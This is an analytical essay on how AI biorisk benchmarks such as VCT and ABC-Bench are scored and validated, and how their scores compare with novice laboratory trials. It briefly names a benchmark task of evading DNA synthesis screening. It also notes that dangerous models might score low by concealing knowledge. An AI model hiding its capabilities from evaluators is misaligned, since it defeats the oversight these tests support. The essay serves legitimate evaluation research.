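| Low scorers (40 people, 20 models) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| High scorers (20 people, 40 models) | 15 | 30 | 4 | 32 |
| Share of all 60 | 42% | 58% | 10% | 67% |

Models do better than people on the transposition item overall, but only because more of the models are high scorers. Within each band, people and models are equally likely to be right, so the odds ratio is exactly 1. On the serial number item, models do much better than people in both bands. Because the bands are the same size, the division in steps 2 and 3 cancels out, and the odds ratio is (8 × 38 + 32 × 16) / (12 × 2 + 8 × 4) = 816/56, or about 14.6. Its natural logarithm, 2.7, estimates how much easier the item is for models on the difficulty scale, if *a* is 1.

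A few items of this kind have little effect on a model's estimated ability, but many of them can make the model look more able than it is. Imagine 100 items that all have a difficulty of 0 for people. For a model with an ability of 0, 70 of them are just as hard and the other 30 are 3 units easier. The model will score about 64%. A person would need an ability of 0.56 to get that score, so an analyst using the human difficulties would estimate the model's ability at 0.56 instead of 0, although its advantage is limited to the 30 items.

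A model and a human expert can also get the same score with opposite strengths. A clarinettist might answer 80% of the questions about playing and 20% of those about catalogues, while a model does the reverse. If the test has equal numbers of each, both score 50%, but the clarinettist would be better at helping someone whose clarinet squeaks.

A weakness of this check is that analysts use the rest of the test to judge who is equally able. If 90 of 100 items came from catalogues, matching on total score would group excellent musicians with models with only catalogue knowledge. The check would then flag the ten playing items as favouring people and pass most of the others. Analysts need some *anchor* items that they trust to work equally well for both groups, and it is hard to say which virology questions would qualify. If every item favoured models by the same amount, no calculation on the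 test's own answers could distinguish this from greater ability.

A question's difficulty can shift greatly even when all the test-takers are models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' results on the same benchmark items in English and in other languages. On average, 31.8% of the MMLU items tested showed significant differential functioning relative to English, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.50 units. For Swahili the share was 69%. A question's subject matter evidently doesn't determine its difficulty, and people and models differ in more than language.

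*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to use models as substitute students, including a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 items from a national test in Brazil. According to the review, models can sometimes put items in roughly the right order of difficulty but get the level of difficulty wrong. That would be a serious problem for an expert baseline, which compares levels.

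A flagged item can still be a good one. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) trained language models on 42,180 items from American school tests to predict which ones would function differently for different groups of students. Many of the words it linked to such differences belonged to small topics that the test-makers had included on purpose. Similarly, a VCT question that favours people because it depends on experience of handling cells may be one of the most valuable in the set, and removing it would make the test worse even if the comparison looked fairer.

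VCT has too few expert answers per question to do any of this question by question, because each virologist answered only part of the test. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) shows what can go wrong. It compared stronger and weaker students on an exam using logistic regression, which predicts each answer from ability and group. For one item, the estimated shift was 76.61 log-odds, which would multiply a student's odds of success by about 10<sup>33</sup>. A shift that large almost certainly means there were too few answers of one kind to fit the regression.

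SecureBio could group the questions before looking at the results, for example into those about widely published procedures and those about procedures that people mostly learn from colleagues. Pooling the answers within each group would provide enough data to compare the groups. If models led the virologists by the same margin in both, it would be more reasonable to put models and virologists on one scale. If the lead came mainly from the widely published procedures, that would suggest that the comparison favors whoever has read more.

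### Scores above the expert level

A test is *saturated* when the leading models come so close to the highest attainable score that differences between them carry little information. Models can pass the expert baseline on a test that is not saturated. On VCT, they have more than doubled the virologists' score but still miss over 40% of the questions.

Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. Over that period, the best score on the text-only part of VCT more than quadrupled, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. Several models matched or exceeded experts on the biology questions in GPQA and WMDP and on a set of DNA-cloning problems.

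The scoring rule exaggerates the fourfold rise. With seven statements per question, raising the score from 11% to 44% requires raising the share of statements judged correctly from about 73% to 89%.

Justen found that model scores levelled off well below 100% on the biology parts of WMDP and MMLU and on PubMedQA, a medical test. He takes this as a sign of saturation and of errors in the tests. Wrong or ambiguous answer keys explain the plateau better than a gap in knowledge shared by all the models, because the models kept improving on harder biology tests over the same period. The right reference point for such a test is the level at which scores stop rising. If the expert baseline is close to that level, the test can't show how far ahead of the experts a model is.

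RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked at the same question with newer data. It used item response theory to study what benchmark results reveal about new AI capabilities. It found that many tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder ones still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that should, in theory, be relevant to real-world risks.

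An average score can hide large gains on hard tasks. Suppose 80 of 100 tasks are so easy that both an old and a new model get 98% of them right, while accuracy on the other 20 rises from 20% to 60%. The overall score rises only from 82% to 90%, which looks like a small gain on a test the old model had nearly mastered, although the new model is three times as likely to succeed on the hard tasks. Developers who report averages over old question sets may therefore be understating recent progress. However, the link between the hard tasks and real risk rests on theory, and a task that separates models well may be of little use to an attacker.

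HPCT may also be approaching a plateau. All 13 models in the *Beam Model Technical Report* beat the expert reference of 31%, and the best five, from five different developers, scored between 60% and 61%. These five may be equally good, or their scores may be limited by the same 40 or so questions with faulty or disputed answer keys. Comparing their wrong answers would help distinguish these explanations, since shared wrong answers would suggest that the keys are at fault.

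Cai describes many biology tests as "pretty much saturated" and says measuring performance beyond human level will need new tools. SecureBio now publishes its scores on a dashboard, partly to detect when a test saturates. Donoughe points to a problem that better statistics won't fix, which is that experts write the questions and check the answer keys, so they can no longer supply the right answers once a model knows more than they do. On VCT, a model would lose a mark for correctly rejecting a mistaken consensus.

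## Whether scores predict performance outside the test

A model that beats every virologist on VCT may not be good at virology or able to help someone else do it. To find out, researchers have to compare its score with evidence from outside the test.

### Convergent, discriminant and criterion evidence

*Convergent evidence* is a high correlation between tests that are meant to measure the same thing. *Discriminant evidence* is a lower correlation between tests that are meant to measure different things. *Criterion evidence* is a correlation between scores on a test and an outcome outside the test that people care about for its own sake.

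Suppose a conservatoire has two written tests of transposition. If applicants who do well on one also do well on the other, that is convergent evidence. If both tests correlate just as strongly with a geography exam, they may be measuring general education or patience with exams. The conservatoire can only find out whether high scorers can transpose at sight in a rehearsal by observing them in one.

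In Jin and colleagues' study, models ranked in nearly the same order on the hazard-specific items as on the whole question bank. This correlation could be taken as convergent evidence that the whole bank measures hazardous knowledge. But because most of the bank covers ordinary science, it also suggests that the hazard-specific items measure little that ordinary science questions don't.

### General ability in 4,395 models

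Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for separate abilities in a much larger group of 4,395 open models. The study used their scores on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests with no biology. The puzzles include keeping track of objects as people swap them and detecting sarcasm.

Models that did well on one kind of puzzle usually did well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.64. Part of the reason was size, measured in parameters (the values a model learns in training). After Kearns subtracted the score that size alone would predict, the average correlation fell to 0.48.

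To look for abilities behind the scores, Kearns used factor analysis, which treats each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities plus error:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

Here *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* its hidden abilities, *L* the weight of each ability in each test, and *e* the error. If two tests measure the same ability, both should have a large weight on it, and a test of something else should have a small one. The standard version of this analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzles shared and had the largest weight on 15 of the 19 puzzles. Model size explained 47% of the differences between models on this factor, and Kearns concludes that the factor is a stand-in for size.

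That conclusion goes further than the results support. Over half of the variation in the factor was unrelated to size. When Kearns added size to the analysis and converted the scores to a scale that allows for guessing and for the flattening of scores near 100%, three smaller factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But converting the scores without adding size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the conversion probably caused most of the change.

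The safer conclusion is that models differ in a general ability, which is partly caused by size and which an analyst can easily mistake for a specific skill. Kearns also tried to predict scores on each kind of puzzle from scores on the others. The average squared error was 1.16 with the new method and 1.47 with an earlier one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predictions from size alone had an error of 3.56. A model's scores on other kinds of puzzle therefore predicted its score on a new kind much better than its size did.

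A higher virology score could also reflect general ability. Claude Opus 5 scored higher on VCT than its predecessor, but newer models usually do better on law exams too. The increase alone can't show whether the new model learned more virology or improved at everything. Someone worried about misuse may not care, since the model can pass on the answers either way. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to know whether removing virology papers from the training data worked, or whether the virology test is worth running at all.

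### Whether a hazard score adds anything

A direct way to find out is to predict an outcome from a general score, then add the hazard score and see how much the prediction improves. The outcome could be how much each model helps novices with a harmless laboratory problem. Let *r*<sub>g</sub> be the correlation between the general score and the outcome, *r*<sub>h</sub> the correlation between the hazard score and the outcome, and *r*<sub>gh</sub> the correlation between the two scores. The general score alone explains a share *r*<sub>g</sub>² of the variation in the outcome. Adding the hazard score increases that share by

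(*r*<sub>h</sub> − *r*<sub>g</sub>*r*<sub>gh</sub>)² / (1 − *r*<sub>gh</sub>²)

Suppose that *r*<sub>g</sub> is 0.6, so the general score explains 36% of the variation.

| Correlation between the two scores | Correlation of hazard score with outcome | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 13 points |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 12 points |

In the first row, the hazard score and the general score each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome. The hazard score adds almost nothing to the prediction because it mostly repeats the general score. A developer who looked only at the hazard score's correlation would still think the test useful.

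Researchers would need about 36 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the 13-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, and about 260 for the 2-point gain. Each model would need its own trial with people, and a trial large enough to give clear results costs millions of dollars, according to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*.

A cheaper design would compare two models that differ only in hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models come close to this. If novices did better with the unfiltered model than with a filtered one that was otherwise equally able, the hazardous knowledge would explain the difference. However, their models were small, and perhaps neither would help anyone much.

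### Novices answering test questions with models

Zhang and colleagues also measured what people could do with AI models. The ten non-scientists answered some of the written questions with AI and others without it. Each of the 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one long exercise, either with AI or without. People using AI could consult several models and compare their answers. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

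Zhang and colleagues write that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) with and without models. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The two measures are close only because accuracy was low. If novices had started at 50%, they would have reached 81% with the same odds ratio.

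On VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for virologists. Two people attempted each of the 60 questions, presumably one in each condition. If so, the 27.7% comes from 60 answers, and its margin of error is about 11 points either way, probably more because so few people gave those answers. The scores are good evidence that the models helped, but weak evidence that novices with models are better than virologists, who also answered a different mix of questions. Novices with models beat the expert average on three of the four tests that reported one. On the fourth, SecureBio's test of molecular biology, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%.

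Models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with access to models. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. About 83% of participants with AI tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. A person who can't tell which of two models is right may well choose the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

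Humanity's Last Exam was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8%, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But the set had only 18 questions, so 27.8% probably means five correct answers, about one more than expected from the best model alone. Participants also found copies of some questions online, which may have raised their scores.

Six of the eight outcomes in this study were question sets, and VCT and Humanity's Last Exam had both been filtered. A novice who pasted every VCT question into a model and copied the reply would get the model's score. The results therefore confirm that untrained people can get good answers from a model, which was not certain beforehand, but they are not independent evidence that the answers would work in a laboratory. A wrong answer key, or wording that gives the answer away, affects the novice's score in the same way as the model's. Test questions also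 give the novice an expert's description of the problem, whereas in a laboratory the novice would have to notice what had gone wrong and describe it without help.

The longest exercise, a virology design task of up to 13 hours, resembles real work more closely, but the models gave no significant benefit. People averaged 58.2% without AI and 53.4% with it. There are several possible reasons. Participants had the key scientific paper from the start, so they didn't need a model to find it. Their instructions also left out a required section, so the researchers marked the last part on seven criteria instead of ten. Only 15 people attempted the task, so even a large benefit could have gone undetected.

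### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) replaced the test questions with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Staff gave them objectives but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

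The five tasks together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

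The interval does exclude very large effects. An odds ratio of 4.16, like the one Zhang and colleagues found, would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 23%. That is 3.4 times as high, which is above the interval's upper limit of 2.62. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. These models greatly improved novices' answers but made at most a moderate difference to how many novices finished the laboratory work in eight weeks. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed, but the contrast is large enough to matter.

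After seeing that there were too few completions for their planned analysis, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI access could have modestly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. Because this analysis was not planned, it deserves less weight than the main result. The estimate also applies to single tasks, and someone could get better at each of them and still not finish the sequence.

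Models seem to have helped most with growing cells. About 69% of people with models succeeded at this task, compared with 55% of people without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Those 21 leads are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so a lead at one step tends to carry over.

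The records show some of the reasons for the gap between answers and laboratory work. On the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without them, but their requests were correct about as often. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that are hard to put in writing. Using models more did not predict success at growing cells. Restrictions on the models' answers probably don't explain the gap, because the safety classifiers were switched off.

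This trial is the closest thing to criterion evidence for VCT, because Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their VCT scores. One of them, o3, had outscored most virologists. The results therefore count against the last of the four steps set out at the start, inferring expert-level help from an above-expert score. They don't show whether models with higher VCT scores help more, because participants could switch freely among the models, so the trial didn't compare models with different scores.

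### What the trial implies for models of late 2026

The trial doesn't show how much a current model would help, because the best models available to its participants came out in August 2025, near the end of the eight weeks. VCT scores have risen since then, and newer systems may avoid some of the errors that held people back. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology tools that make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

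Other features of the trial could have made the benefit look smaller than it would be elsewhere. Participants had eight weeks and couldn't study the tasks between sessions, while a determined person could take a year. Almost all of them were novices, so the trial provides little evidence about people with partial training, who may be better at spotting bad advice. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the tasks and split the work into separate parts, so participants avoided difficulties that someone starting from nothing would face.

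Few of Hong's participants finished, even though they had models that outscored experts, so a developer who reports that a 2026 model outscores experts has not shown that it would make novices succeed. The trial's result of 5.2% against 6.6% is also not evidence that current models are harmless, because the trial was too small to establish even that the 2025 models made no difference.

### Tasks instead of questions

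Tasks that a model has to carry out by itself fall between written tests and laboratory trials. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three. In one, the model designs DNA fragments that will join into a longer sequence. In another, it has to get fragments past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the third, it writes a program for a laboratory robot that joins DNA.

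Tasks that ask a model to produce a design or program avoid several weaknesses of filtered questions. They have no answer options, so a model can't pick the longest one. Software checks whether the design or program meets set criteria, so specialists don't need to agree on one correct answer, though the criteria could still contain mistakes. The model also has to complete every step instead of recognising the right answer.

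Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 94%, 78% and 100% on the three tasks, and human experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20%. Liu and colleagues write that every model they tested beat the median expert on all three tasks, but three of the eight models refused the screening task every time and have no score on it. The averages exclude refused attempts, so some of the other scores are based on fewer than half of the planned attempts.

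The experts scored low partly because of the format. Each task required a Python program, and several experts lost marks to coding errors despite having at least two years of Python experience. In ordinary work, many would have used a dedicated design tool. Only 9 to 13 experts did each task, and they received no feedback while working. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can do most of the work by writing code. This is a problem of discriminant evidence, because a model could outscore biologists mainly by being a better programmer. It would be useful to check whether the scores rank models differently from an ordinary coding test.

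Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a laboratory. They used o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, with a commercial kit and the supplier's instructions. A human assistant showed the model photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were, ran its programs and passed back any error messages. The model corrected its programs, and all three attempts produced the right DNA, which the team confirmed by sequencing.

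The laboratory result is a kind of criterion evidence that no multiple-choice score can provide, since the DNA either has the intended sequence or doesn't. But three successes are only a small amount of evidence, because a model with a true success rate of 37% would still succeed three times in a row 5% of the time. The model did better in the laboratory than in simulation, where it often failed to check its own work, so the simulated test may understate what a model can do when someone points out its errors.

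In the trial by Hong and colleagues, DNA assembly was one of the tasks people struggled with most. They had to choose their own materials and do the work by hand, whereas in Liu's check the robot did the handling and the materials came in a kit. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that models may help more where a machine does the manual work. Zhang and colleagues also tested people who could program but knew little biology on ABC-Bench. On fragment design, they averaged 16.7% without models and 77.8% with them. This gain is harder to dismiss as copying an answer key, though the task was still computer-based.

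### The dispute over biological tests

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the evidence published by eight AI companies up to June 2025. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg consider VCT more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it targets practical virology, but they doubt that any multiple-choice test can establish that a model would help an amateur. Companies gave so few details about most of their other evaluations that outsiders could not tell what these measured.

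Sceptics raise two main objections that they think existing evaluations don't fully answer. The first is that written tests can't measure the laboratory skills people learn only through practice. The second is that making a biological weapon also takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and difficult to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg find both objections reasonable but suspect that people overstate the first.

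The laboratory trial, published eight months later, partly supports Hong and colleagues. Growing cells was supposed to be a good example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, yet 55% of novices managed it with only the internet, so hands-on skill was less of an obstacle for that task than Hong and colleagues had expected. But more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the full sequence, with or without models.

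SecureBio accepts most of the criticism. It concedes in its essay that the link between test performance and potential for harm is "poorly understood", and that a model trained to do well on tests may improve at tests more than at biology. It ranks evidence in four tiers, which from lowest to highest are theoretical arguments, tests run on a computer, laboratory studies with people, and actual incidents. SecureBio defends computer tests mainly on cost and speed. Developing a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. Researchers might repeat a good laboratory study once a year, and by the time they publish it, companies have usually released new models.

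SecureBio builds such tests and so has an interest in their use, but the argument about timing is sound. A company that has to decide next week whether to release a model can't wait for an eight-week trial. This justifies using tests when nothing better is available, but it doesn't justify reading more into their scores. Ho and Berg are more critical but reach a similar practical view. They thought the evidence that Claude Opus 4 could help amateurs was not strong, but they agreed with Anthropic's decision to add safeguards because nobody could rule out that it would help them.

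A more ambitious proposal in the essay is to find "correlates of uplift", similar to the blood measurements that vaccine researchers use to estimate protection without waiting for people to fall ill. Researchers would search the records of a laboratory trial for places where a model's advice helped or misled someone, and turn them into test questions. For example, if Hong's participants lost weeks to wrong DNA sequences, researchers could ask a newer model for the same sequences and count how many it gets right.

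Such a test would have a much better claim to relevance than one based on experts' guesses about what matters. A single trial can supply the questions, but researchers would need several trials with models of different ability to show that scores predict how much a model helps. So far, SecureBio considers only Hong's trial large enough. A newer model that corrects one mistake might also only get the novice as far as the next obstacle.

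### Whether a low score can rule out risk

Ho and Berg agree with SecureBio that low scores are more informative than high ones. They take poor performance as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call good performance "highly ambiguous". Li and colleagues reasoned the same way about WMDP.

How much more informative a low score is depends on how often a dangerous model would get one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help an attacker, and that 60% of harmless models would score above the experts. The table uses invented inputs to show how the developer would revise the 20% estimate after seeing the score.

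| Share of dangerous models that would score high | Chance of danger after a high score | Chance of danger after a low score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 28% | 3% |
| 70% | 23% | 16% |

In the first row, a high score hardly changes the estimate, while a low one cuts it from 20% to 3%. In the second row, 30% of dangerous models get low scores because they refuse questions, lack tools they would have in real use, or conceal knowledge, so a low score provides little reassurance. SecureBio therefore limits its claim to models from which testers have tried to get the best possible performance.

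Even a 3% chance of danger may be too high to justify removing safeguards. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. If it does 100 times as much harm, restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. In that case, a developer in the first row should keep the safeguards after either a low or a high score, even though the low score is better evidence.

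After non-expert filtering, a low score shows only that a model lacks the harder knowledge. The model may still save a novice time on the easier parts of the work. In the laboratory trial, models seemed to help most with growing cells, which most novices managed without them. To rule out this kind of help, a developer would also need the easier questions that the filter discards.

Leading models now score well above experts on VCT, so only weaker models and those whose developers removed biology from the training data can still get reassuringly low scores. To be reassured about a leading model, its developer would need a task that any dangerous model could complete but their model can't, even with good tools and several attempts.
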